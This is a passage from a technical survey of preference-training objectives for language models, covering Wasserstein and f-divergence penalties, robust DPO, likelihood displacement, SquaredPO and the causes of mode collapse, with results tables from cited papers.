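Suppose the reference model writes "cat" 79% of the time, "dog" 19%, and "kitten" and "table" 1% each. One policy swaps the probabilities of "cat" and "kitten", and another swaps those of "cat" and "table". Under KL, the penalty for writing the new most likely word is 8.7 higher than the penalty for writing "cat" in both cases. Under the Wasserstein distance, with the invented costs from the first section and no smoothing, the difference is 1 for "kitten" and 10 for "table".

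The transport penalty also produces a different kind of target policy. For a single token choice, let $r_i$ be the average reward of the responses that continue from token $i$. Without smoothing, the objective is a sum of $P_{ij}(r_i-\beta C_{ij})$, and the only remaining constraint is that each column of $P$ sums to its reference probability. The best plan therefore moves all the probability of reference token $j$ to whichever token $i$ has the highest $r_i-\beta C_{ij}$.

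If "kitten" earns a reward 2 units higher than the other words and $\beta=1$, all 79% moves from "cat" to "kitten", because the gain of 2 exceeds the penalty of 1. The probability of "dog" does not move, because the penalty would be 4. Under RLHF's usual target with $\beta=1$, "kitten" would have a probability of only 7%. The two penalties have different units, though, so the same $\beta$ does not make them equally strong. Smoothing makes the switch gradual by splitting the probability of token $j$ among tokens $i$ in proportion to $\exp(\lambda(r_i/\beta-C_{ij}))$.

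A transport penalty thus preserves differences in meaning but can eliminate variety among near-synonyms. It also doesn't limit the factor by which a rare token's probability can grow if the token lies close to a common one. The chi-squared penalty in χPO is meant to impose such a limit, so a Wasserstein penalty offers less protection when the reward model overrates a rare variant of a common word.

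### How WPR performed

Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and to hold helpful conversations (HH-RLHF). They changed only the penalty and its strength, $\beta$, and chose the best $\beta$ for each penalty. The table gives win rates as judged by GPT-4o.

| Penalty | TL;DR, against starting model | TL;DR, against KL | HH-RLHF, against starting model | HH-RLHF, against KL |
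|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 84.8% | – | 82.8% | – |
| Forward KL | 31.6% | 4.0% | 80.8% | 56.4% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 54.0% | 20.4% | 74.4% | 42.4% |
| Total variation | 36.4% | 5.2% | 74.8% | 37.6% |
| Chi-squared | 90.4% | 54.0% | 79.6% | 34.4% |
| Wasserstein | 92.4% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 61.6% |

The evaluation was small. Each figure comes from 50 randomly chosen prompts, with five repeats, so the 60.8% is 152 wins in 250 comparisons. If the comparisons are independent, the 95% interval is about 55% to 67%. The repeats used new samples of prompts and responses but did not retrain the model, so they do not measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

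With Gemma-7B on TL;DR, the Wasserstein penalty's win rate over KL was only 53.2%, too close to an even split to distinguish with 250 comparisons. A chat version of Qwen1.5 with 1.8 billion parameters reached 56.0% on dialogue. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of ten, Gemma-2B scored 4.27 with the Wasserstein penalty and 4.00 with KL, but forward KL scored 4.25. On a coding test, which avoids the problem of a model judge, CodeGemma-7B solved 8.8% of 5,000 problems at the first attempt with the Wasserstein penalty and 8.3% with KL.

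The win rate over KL depended heavily on the number of Sinkhorn rounds. On TL;DR, it was 60.8% with 10 rounds, 32.8% with 5 and 53.6% with 30. Na and colleagues attribute the drop at 5 rounds to incomplete convergence. The truncations may also contribute to this sensitivity. If a token has no neighbour within reach, each further round multiplies its $u_i$ by $\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref},i}$, which adds $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log(\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref},i})$ to its penalty. For that token, the penalty therefore behaves like a KL penalty whose strength depends on the number of rounds.

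The KL and Wasserstein penalties were also strongly correlated during training (0.92). The Wasserstein penalty was usually more lenient after each was scaled by its chosen $\beta$, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from recognising similar words and how much from a looser penalty. Tuning $\beta$ separately for each method should reduce the second effect.

Na and colleagues do not measure the diversity of responses in the main paper or its appendix. The closest evidence is a comparison in which the embeddings of the ten most probable next tokens were about 5% closer together under the Wasserstein penalty than under KL. They interpret this as semantic coherence, and the result gives no reason to expect more varied answers.

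### PLOT: transport towards preferred words

*PLOT* (Zhu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses transport to pull the policy towards a target instead of holding it near the reference model. It adds a term to an existing loss, such as DPO's, that measures the transport cost from the policy's next-token distribution to a fixed distribution over the vocabulary, which is the same for every prompt and position.

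To build it, they count how often each token appears in all the chosen responses and in all the rejected ones, and take the difference $d_i$ between the two frequencies. Some differences are negative, so they subtract the lowest one, $d_{\min}$, from all of them and rescale the results to add up to one. The differences sum to zero, so for a vocabulary of $n$ tokens the target works out as

$$t_i=\frac{1}{n}\left(1+\frac{d_i}{|d_{\min}|}\right).$$

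A token that is equally common in chosen and rejected responses gets $1/n$. Suppose the largest fall in frequency is one percentage point and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's. The total variation distance between the target and a uniform distribution is then less than 0.1%. The preference data therefore change the target only slightly, and training towards it mostly pushes the model to spread probability over the whole vocabulary.

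The transport cost is equally rough. PLOT charges the difference between the lengths of two embedding vectors, $\big|\lVert e_i\rVert-\lVert e_j\rVert\big|$, so moving probability between two tokens is free if their vectors are equally long, even if they point in opposite directions. In return, the problem has only one dimension and needs no Sinkhorn algorithm. One sorts the tokens by length $x_i$, computes the cumulative probabilities $F$ of the two distributions, and adds up the gaps:

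$$\sum_i\big|F_{\pi}(x_i)-F_{t}(x_i)\big|\,(x_{i+1}-x_i).$$

The results are better than this construction suggests. Zhu and colleagues added the term to four losses, including DPO and AOT, and trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 harmlessness examples. They then tested the models with six kinds of attack designed to elicit harmful answers, and the extra term lowered the attack success rate in all 72 comparisons. The next table shows results for three of these attacks on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model: direct requests written by another model, requests improved over several rounds using examples, and GCG's adversarial strings. It also includes DEFT, an earlier method that uses the frequency differences directly as weights on log-probabilities.

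| Loss | Direct requests | Improved requests | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 8.5% | 25.8% | 30.1% |
| DPO with DEFT | 5.7% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| DPO with PLOT, every move costs 1 | 4.9% | 17.8% | 27.3% |
| DPO with PLOT, full version | 4.4% | 16.9% | 26.8% |

When all moves of probability mass are weighted equally, the Wasserstein distance equals total variation. PLOT with this distance achieved about half of the full method's improvement on one of the six attacks and at least 86% of it on the other five. The embeddings therefore account for little of PLOT's benefit. A run with an exactly uniform target would show how much the preference data contribute, but Zhu and colleagues do not report one.

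They also do not test refusals of harmless requests, so some of the added safety may come from refusing more often. After harmlessness training, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 17.9% to 13.6% with DPO and 14.1% with PLOT. In a separate run on helpfulness data, GPT-4 rated PLOT's answers 8.7 out of ten and DPO's 7.9.

### Protecting against different preferences

In the robust version of DPO by Xu and colleagues, neither distribution is the policy. One is the distribution of the training data, where each example consists of a prompt, two responses and a label. The other is an unknown distribution of examples that the model might face after release, when users may differ from the original labellers. Training minimises the loss for the worst distribution $P$ within a distance $\rho$ of the training distribution $P_0$:

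$$\min_\pi\;\max_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(z;\pi)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the DPO loss on an example $z$. A smaller $\rho$ keeps the hypothetical users closer to the original labellers. It does not bring the policy closer to any target.

Wasserstein DPO uses a transport distance for $D$ but doesn't specify the underlying metric between examples. Searching over all distributions within distance $\rho$ of the training data is impractical, so Xu and colleagues use an approximation for small $\rho$. If example $i$ moves a small distance $s_i$, its loss rises by at most about $s_ig_i$, where $g_i$ is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the example. The limit applies to squared distance, so the average of $s_i^2$ cannot exceed $\rho^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average loss rises by at most about $\rho\sqrt{\text{mean}(g_i^2)}$, and training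 adds this amount to the DPO loss. The penalty discourages policies whose loss changes sharply when an example changes slightly.

KL DPO uses a KL divergence for $D$. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a KL set can only reweight existing examples, while a Wasserstein set can also move them. The worst-case reweighting under KL is proportional to $\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$, where a smaller $\tau$ concentrates training on the pairs with the highest loss. At $\tau=1$, a pair's total weight in the gradient is proportional to $e^{-m}$, so a pair with a margin of −4 counts 55 times as much as one with a margin of 0, compared with about twice as much under ordinary DPO. The extra weight helps if high losses come from an under-represented group of users, but it makes matters worse if they come from wrong labels.

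Both versions have weaker statistical guarantees than DPO. For a simple class of policies, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the learned parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ examples, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO. Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for DPO. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could match DPO's rate.

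In a test with GPT-2, the training labels mostly favoured text that expressed fear, and the evaluation gradually shifted towards anger. DPO did best when the evaluation matched the training labels but got worse quickly as the two diverged, while both robust versions stayed steady. Larger Llama 3 models were trained on a reward model's preferences and then evaluated on standard benchmarks for instruction following (IFEval), mathematics (MATH) and multi-step reasoning (MUSR).

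| Model | Loss | IFEval | MATH | MUSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | DPO | 55% | 8% | 36% |
| | Wasserstein DPO | 62% | 6% | 36% |
| | KL DPO, τ = 0.005 | 74% | 19% | 35% |
| 8 billion parameters | DPO | 62% | 3% | 44% |
| | KL DPO, τ = 0.01 | 75% | 22% | 36% |

The largest gains came from KL DPO, which does not use a Wasserstein distance. Wasserstein DPO needs an extra gradient computation, and Xu and colleagues lacked the resources to run it on the 8-billion-parameter model. They give no scores for the models before training, so these results do not show whether KL DPO improved mathematical ability or merely avoided damage that DPO caused.

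Researchers disagree about which shifts a method should protect against. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that more data can reduce uncertainty about prompts and responses but not the noise in human preferences, so it allows only the preference probabilities to vary. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) instead addresses shifts in prompts, with a limit on total variation. *TPO* (2026) criticises earlier methods for not covering shifts between groups, prompts and preferences in a single objective.

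The choice also matters for Xu and colleagues' approach. If new users disagree with the old ones about a pair, the text stays the same but the label flips. Reweighting cannot produce a label that is absent from the data, and a penalty on small changes to an example protects against a flipped label only indirectly, if at all.

### From tokens to whole responses

The main objection to token-level transport is that the meaning of a response is not the sum of the meanings of its tokens. "Yes" and "no" appear in similar contexts and may have similar embeddings, but they can begin opposite answers. Conversely, two responses can make the same points in a different order, and a token-level penalty may be large where they diverge. Fixed embeddings also give an ambiguous word such as "bank" the same vector in every sentence.

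Na and colleagues' measurements partly support the objection. They compared each penalty with BERTScore, which uses a language model to judge how similar two texts are in meaning. A lower Wasserstein penalty went with greater similarity, but the correlation was only 0.22 on summaries and 0.17 on dialogue. The correlation for KL was weaker, at 0.17 and 0.02, so token embeddings do add some information about meaning. However, better embeddings did not obviously help. The 2-billion-parameter policy had a win rate over KL of 60.8% when it used costs from its own embeddings and 55.6% when it used costs from the 7-billion-parameter model.

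A more direct approach would compare distributions over whole responses, with a transport cost based on what each response means. No published method of preference training appears to minimise a Wasserstein distance of this kind. The closest method is *OTROPE* (2026), which embeds whole prompt-response pairs and computes the transport distance between two distributions of them. It uses rated responses from one model to estimate how well another would perform, but does not train either model.

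*An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, 2025) reviews methods that make Wasserstein distances easier to compute by projecting high-dimensional vectors onto many lines and solving a one-dimensional problem on each. A developer could sample responses from the policy and the reference model, embed them and compare the two collections this way. Choosing a cost function that remains reliable during training is harder than this computation. If an embedding model places a correct answer close to a fluent but wrong one, the policy can move from the first to the second with almost no change in the distance.

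## Why can the probability of the preferred response fall during training?

DPO training increases the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, and this margin can grow while the chosen response becomes less likely. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. In an example with invented numbers, a prompt has four possible responses and the dataset compares only the first two.

| | Reference model | Intended result | Harmless displacement | Harmful displacement |
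|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 30% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Rejected | 20% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Not compared, same meaning as chosen | 25% | 25% | 70% | 19% |
| Not compared, opposite meaning | 25% | 20% | 19% | 70% |
| Margin, β = 1 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

All three trained policies have a DPO loss of 0.14, down from 0.69 for the reference model. In the last two columns, the probability of the chosen response has fallen by two thirds, but that of the rejected response has fallen by 95%, so the margin is as large as in the intended result. The freed probability has gone to responses that do not appear in the loss.

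### When a fall does no harm

A chosen response can lose probability even in the ideal policy. In the first section's example, response B beats response A 73% of the time. But at $\beta=0.5$, B has a probability of 27% under the target policy, down from 30%, because C is better than both.

*MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument that DPO must lower the likelihood of chosen responses. If the chosen responses follow the reference model's distribution, their average log-ratio is

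$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

which is negative as soon as the policy changes. The condition is roughly true if supervised fine-tuning used the same chosen responses. It fails if people picked the better of two samples from the reference model, since a policy can then raise the winners at the expense of the losers.

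Won and colleagues also offer a benign explanation for displacement. Their differential information distribution describes the change that training has to make. If it covers many responses, learning it smooths the policy, and the chosen responses lose probability to other acceptable ones. Their experiments suggest that the distribution is usually this broad for instruction-following datasets, and that learning it helps the model follow general instructions.

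### When the opposite answer gains

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, tested displacement in a very simple setting. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answer was a single token. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one preference pair. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

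| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes | No | 96% → 27% | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | "Yes", a variant of "No" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "No" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | "No", "Never", "Maybe", variants of "Sure" |

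The variants differ only in capitals or a leading space, so their gains in probability are harmless. The harmful gains occurred when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings. Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets or the initial fine-tuning. But displacement occurred even with a single prompt and one-token answers, so neither long responses nor large datasets are necessary for it. It also occurred without the initial fine-tuning and with IPO in place of DPO.

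The same team then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B. The models were trained only to refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

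### How similar responses drag each other down

A loss that depends only on the margin allows the preferred response's probability to fall but does not force it to. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO step raises a response's probability when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance implied by the current policy. A preferred response that wins every comparison in the data therefore becomes more probable if training can adjust each response separately. In a real network, responses share parameters, so an update to one response can also change the probability of others.

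At each position, the network computes a vector $h$ from the text so far. Every token $v$ has its own vector $W_v$, and the inner product $\langle W_v,h\rangle$ is the token's logit, the score that the softmax function converts into a probability. When the two responses are single tokens, DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{chosen}}-W_{\text{rejected}}$. This changes the logit of every token in proportion to

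$$\langle W_v,\;W_{\text{chosen}}-W_{\text{rejected}}\rangle.$$

The chosen token loses probability if its logit rises by less than the probability-weighted average change across all tokens. Suppose each token's vector is a single number for how affirmative the token is, with 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its hidden state in the affirmative direction. A step of size 1 adds 1 to the logit of "Yes", subtracts 1 from "No" and subtracts 2 from "Never". "No" then falls from 60% to 21% and "Never" from 10% to 1%, while "Yes" rises from 30% to 78%. Training also adjusts the token vectors, which pushes the chosen token up, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

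For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity). Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the vectors $h$ over all positions in the chosen and rejected responses. The score is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

They sorted pairs from UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs. The higher the score, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, and with low-scoring pairs it rose. Two other measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final vectors, did not predict the drops. The change in probability depends on how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are, which shared wording does not reliably indicate.

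Fisch and colleagues use an even simpler model, which ignores word order and gives each word the same probability wherever it appears. If the vocabulary has six words, all equally likely at first, and "the food was very good" is chosen over "the food was very bad", training raises the probability of "good" and lowers that of "bad". By the time the odds of the chosen sentence over the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, the probability of the chosen sentence has fallen from 0.013% to 0.004%, and that of "good good good good good" has risen from 0.013% to 11%.

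### What happens when training pushes down an unlikely response

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a mechanism called the squeezing effect, which does not require the preferred and dispreferred responses to be similar. When training lowers the probability of one token, the softmax gradient raises every other token's logit in proportion to its own current probability. The most likely of these tokens therefore gains the most probability, and the others can lose some. The table shows a downward push of the same size in two invented cases, leaving out DPO's upward push on the chosen token.

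| | Rejected token unlikely | After push | Rejected token likely | After push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected token | 5% | 0.2% | 70% | 50% |
| Chosen token | 10% | 4% | 10% | 16% |
| Most likely other token | 70% | 90% | 15% | 27% |
| Remaining token | 15% | 6% | 5% | 7% |

If the preferred and dispreferred tokens follow the same text and training can set each logit freely, DPO's upward push on the preferred token exactly cancels the squeezing caused by its downward push on the dispreferred one. But once the two responses diverge, their tokens follow different texts, so the two pushes act on different next-token distributions and their effects may not cancel.

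Ren and Sutherland checked this with Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO on a fixed dataset, the chosen responses, the rejected responses and paraphrases of both all became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. This is hard to reconcile with the smoothing that Won and colleagues describe, although other models and datasets may behave differently.

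*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that a significant part of the fall in the preferred response's probability comes from a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply.

### A theory based on the minimum of f

f-DPO, which replaces the KL penalty with another f-divergence, might seem to offer a way out. Pipano and colleagues show why it often does not. Their argument uses the restricted problem that also leads to the f-DPO loss, in which only responses in the dataset carry a penalty:

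$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\sum_{y\in S_x}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right),$$

where $S_x$ is the set of those responses for the prompt $x$.

Suppose $f(u)$ is lowest at $u=c$, where $c \le 1$, and some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as those in the data. If a response in the data has more than $c$ times its reference probability, moving the excess to the outside response reduces the penalty without reducing the reward. So at the optimum, every response in the data, chosen or rejected, has at most $c$ times its reference probability. For KL, $f(u)=u\log u$ has slope $\log u+1$, which is zero at $u=1/e$, so the chosen and rejected responses must both fall to 37% of their reference probability or less. For χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty, the limit is 57%.

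f-DPO already requires the slope of $f$ to go to minus infinity as $u$ approaches zero. The minimum of $f$ must also lie at $u=1$ or above, so that the optimum does not require the preferred response's probability to fall. Pipano and colleagues present this second condition as necessary but not sufficient for preventing displacement.

The second condition depends on where $f$ has its minimum, which cannot by itself determine what training does. Adding a multiple of $u-1$ to $f$ moves the minimum but leaves the full f-divergence unchanged, because probabilities add up to one. It also leaves the f-DPO loss unchanged, because the constant it adds to the two slopes cancels. For example, KL can equally well use $u\log u-u+1$, which is lowest at $u=1$, and the loss is still exactly DPO. DPO therefore also solves a version of the restricted problem in which no response's probability has to fall.

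### SquaredPO

Pipano and colleagues choose $f(u)=\tfrac12(\log u)^2$, which meets both conditions. Its slope is $(\log u)/u$, and putting this into the f-DPO loss gives SquaredPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SquaredPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\frac{\log u_w}{u_w}-\beta\,\frac{\log u_l}{u_l}\right)\right],\qquad u=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

This is DPO with $\beta$ divided by $u$ for each response. If a response falls to a tenth of its reference probability, its effective $\beta$ is ten times as large, so a small further fall changes the loss a lot. For the chosen response, $(\log u)/u$ peaks at $u=e$, so raising its probability beyond about 2.7 times its reference probability no longer lowers the loss.

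Their summarisation test compared χPO, DPO and SquaredPO. All three started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta=0.01$, and the table gives win rates against that starting model.

| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

Chosen responses still became less likely under SquaredPO, but the drop was much smaller than under DPO. Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first epoch became even less likely in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. After one epoch, the two methods had almost the same length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (29.2% for SquaredPO and 29.6% for DPO).

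SquaredPO thus prevented the damage from long training, but it hardly improved on the starting model. As with χPO, some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty at the same $\beta$. At $\beta=0.01$, the difference inside DPO's loss reaches 2 only when the gap between the two log-ratios is 200. In SquaredPO, it reaches 2 if the rejected response falls to about 2% of its reference probability and the chosen response's probability doesn't change.

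### Comparing the remedies

Reward distillation, the method from Fisch and colleagues that fits margins to a reward model's scores, uses a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-m\big)^2\Big],$$

where $m$ is the margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$. With the true reward and pairs that cover every response, the best policy is RLHF's target. On ordinary data the loss keeps the margin finite but still fixes only a ratio, so both probabilities can fall together.

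A "pessimistic" version adds the forward KL from the reference model to the policy. When this term is estimated on the dataset's responses, minimizing it amounts to raising the likelihood of both the chosen and the rejected response, so it directly counters the fall in the chosen response's probability.

Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on biased data by building summarisation datasets in which the longer summary was preferred between 20% and 80% of the time, while the reward used for evaluation favoured longer summaries. When the longer summary was preferred half the time or less, every distilled version beat DPO and IPO, and the pessimistic version with five reward models generally did best. DPO with the KL term added did no better than distillation. On unbiased dialogue data, distillation from five models beat the supervised starting point 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2%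 for DPO.

A simpler remedy adds a supervised term, $-\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$, to the DPO loss. In the refusal experiment, this term stopped the refusal rate from falling. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the rate further. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more were kept, so effective filtering meant discarding most of the dataset.

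Keeping the probability of the chosen response stable does not protect the model's other abilities. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a supervised term kept the implicit reward of the chosen responses between −0.07 and +0.05, while that of the rejected ones fell to −14.2. The model still got worse at tasks outside the training target. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) therefore also tracks the likelihood of other responses, to distinguish a useful shift in probability from a broad suppression of responses.

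Ren and Sutherland suggest fine-tuning on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before running DPO. The rejected responses are then no longer unlikely when DPO starts, so lowering their probability causes less squeezing. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons against a model trained the usual way, with ChatGPT as judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead changes the optimiser to damp the high-curvature directions in which it finds squeezing grows fastest.

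Sampling the pairs from the policy also weakens the squeezing effect, since a model's own responses are rarely very unlikely. But it does not make the responses in a pair less similar, and it may make similar pairs more common. The model whose refusal rate fell to 33.4% was training on its own responses. In the same experiment, DPO on human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models raised the likelihood of the chosen responses. A developer who samples from the policy therefore still needs to remove pairs that are too alike.

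### Do distribution-matching losses avoid the problem?

For a single pair, pairwise f-PO, pairwise EXO and the Bregman losses push in the same direction as DPO whenever they increase the margin, so a training step can lower the chosen response's probability for the same reasons. AOT compares sorted scores, and its loss depends only on differences between log-ratios, so it does not change if all the log-ratios fall equally. BCO and DDRO give chosen responses a separate term, so a fall in their probability at least increases the loss.

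EXO and f-PO have a weaker form of the same gap when they use many responses. They compare shares within a group, so halving every probability in the group changes nothing they compare. New samples from the reference model can eventually reveal a response that has wrongly gained probability, unless the reference model almost never generates it.

RLHF and f-DPG sample from the policy itself, so they can correct such mistakes quickly if the reward model is sound. For example, in the harmful column of this section's first table, almost every sampled batch would contain the opposite answer. But sampling does not remove the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, which also pushes down low-scoring samples, and defines a score that can identify harmful tokens before each update.

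## Why do preference-trained models give less varied answers, in theory?

A model that avoids likelihood displacement can still give nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. Researchers attribute this to the direction of the KL divergence, to the target policy, or to how training handles disagreement between judges. The remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is the divergence, a developer can change it and keep the target. But if the target itself has only one likely answer, matching it more closely reduces diversity further.

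### The direction of the divergence

Suppose a target policy produces three responses 49%, 2% and 49% of the time, and the model being trained can become only a peaked policy or a uniform one.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49% | 2% | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Peaked policy | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Uniform policy | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.32 | 0.68 |

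Forward KL is lower for the uniform policy, because the peaked policy rarely produces C, which makes up nearly half of the target. Reverse KL is lower for the peaked policy. It averages over the policy's own responses, so rarely producing C adds little to it, while producing B too often, as the uniform policy does, adds a lot. A policy that produced only A would have an infinite forward KL but a reverse KL of 0.71.

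RLHF minimises reverse KL to its target, which may make answers less varied. Li and colleagues attribute collapse in GRPO to reverse KL, arguing that it reinforces the first high-reward solution the model finds. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) likewise describes other f-divergences as a neglected way to stop models' performance over many attempts from falling while their first attempts improve.

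But the table includes only two policies, and both fit the target poorly. If the model can represent the target exactly, forward and reverse KL have the same optimum. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by fitting a target with two peaks. A single bell curve covers one peak under reverse KL and spreads across both under forward KL, whereas a model that sets each probability separately reproduces both peaks under either.

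A language model is much closer to the flexible case, though training may stop before it reaches the optimum. Go and colleagues tested a target that the model could match exactly and found that reverse KL can lower entropy during training. The direction of the divergence can therefore explain a temporary loss of variety, or a lasting one in a model with too little capacity.

Using forward KL as the penalty for leaving the reference model changes the target. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient is not, in general, that of a forward KL towards any fixed target, so the mode-covering intuition doesn't carry over. Minimising forward KL to RLHF's target would instead mean supervised fine-tuning on samples from that target. Generating many responses and fine-tuning on the best ones can be seen as a rough version of this.

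### A target with one dominant answer

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the usual settings ask for a narrow policy in the first place. The log-odds between two responses under RLHF's target are

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}.$$

If two responses are equally likely under the reference model, a small difference in reward becomes a large difference in probability. With a reward difference of 0.1 and $\beta=0.001$, a common setting in reinforcement learning, the response with the higher reward is $e^{100}$, or about $3\times10^{43}$, times as likely as the other.

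*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty "prevents mode collapse", but only in the sense that every response the reference model can generate keeps a probability above zero. One response could still be $10^{43}$ times as likely as another, in which case the less likely one would never appear in practice.

Equal rewards cause a different problem. The last term disappears, so the two responses keep their reference odds whatever the value of $\beta$. If the reference model solves a problem by algebra a thousand times as often as by geometry, and both solutions earn a reward of 1, the target also favors algebra a thousand to one. Switching to any other f-divergence penalty that works in f-DPO leaves this ratio unchanged, because each one multiplies the reference probability by a factor that depends only on the reward.

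When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, two responses are equally likely at only one value of $\beta$, so tuning $\beta$ mostly determines which response dominates. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which the first response has a reward of 0.75, the second has a reward of 1, and the first is about 6.7 times as likely under the reference model. The two are equally likely after training at $\beta=0.132$. The first is 1.3 times as likely as the second at 0.15, but the second is 1.8 times as likely as the first at 0.10 and about ten billion times as likely at 0.01.

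The choice of divergence matters when rewards are unequal. In the f-DPO targets discussed earlier, a chi-squared penalty can split the probability between two good responses where reverse KL gives nearly all of it to one. GX-Chen and colleagues analyse only the two directions of KL, so their argument doesn't rule out that other penalties could produce more varied answers.

The target does not explain every collapse, either. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with equal rewards for both. In all but one run with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving a single answer. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the starting model preferred, but the rest settled on 2. A target that keeps the starting model's odds cannot explain those. Sinha and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could, in which common outcomes get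 more updates and so become more common. In their account, maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and the KL penalty only opposes it.

### Is the penalty too strong or too weak?

In the introduction to their survey, Raheja and Pochhi attribute mode collapse to "overly strong KL penalties", but in their table of failure modes they attribute it to weak regularisation and recommend a stronger penalty.

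The first section's example shows how both could seem true. The rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and the reference model produces the responses 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.

| | Reference model | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the target | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.001 |
| Share of the most likely response | 60% | 54% | 38% | 66% | 99.99% |

Weakening the penalty at first makes the target more varied, because the reward raises the probability of responses that the reference model rarely gives. Weakening it further puts almost all the probability on the best response. A very strong penalty keeps the policy about as narrow as the reference model, so it can preserve a lack of variety but doesn't cause collapse. The survey's table better explains why a policy has become much narrower than its reference model.

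### Building a broader target

If the target is the problem, one remedy is to write a better one. GX-Chen and colleagues do this by changing the rewards, in a method they call mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). For each batch of sampled responses, training goes through these steps:

1. Set a threshold, and count every response whose reward reaches it as good.
2. Pick the good response that the reference model finds most likely. This is the anchor, $z$.
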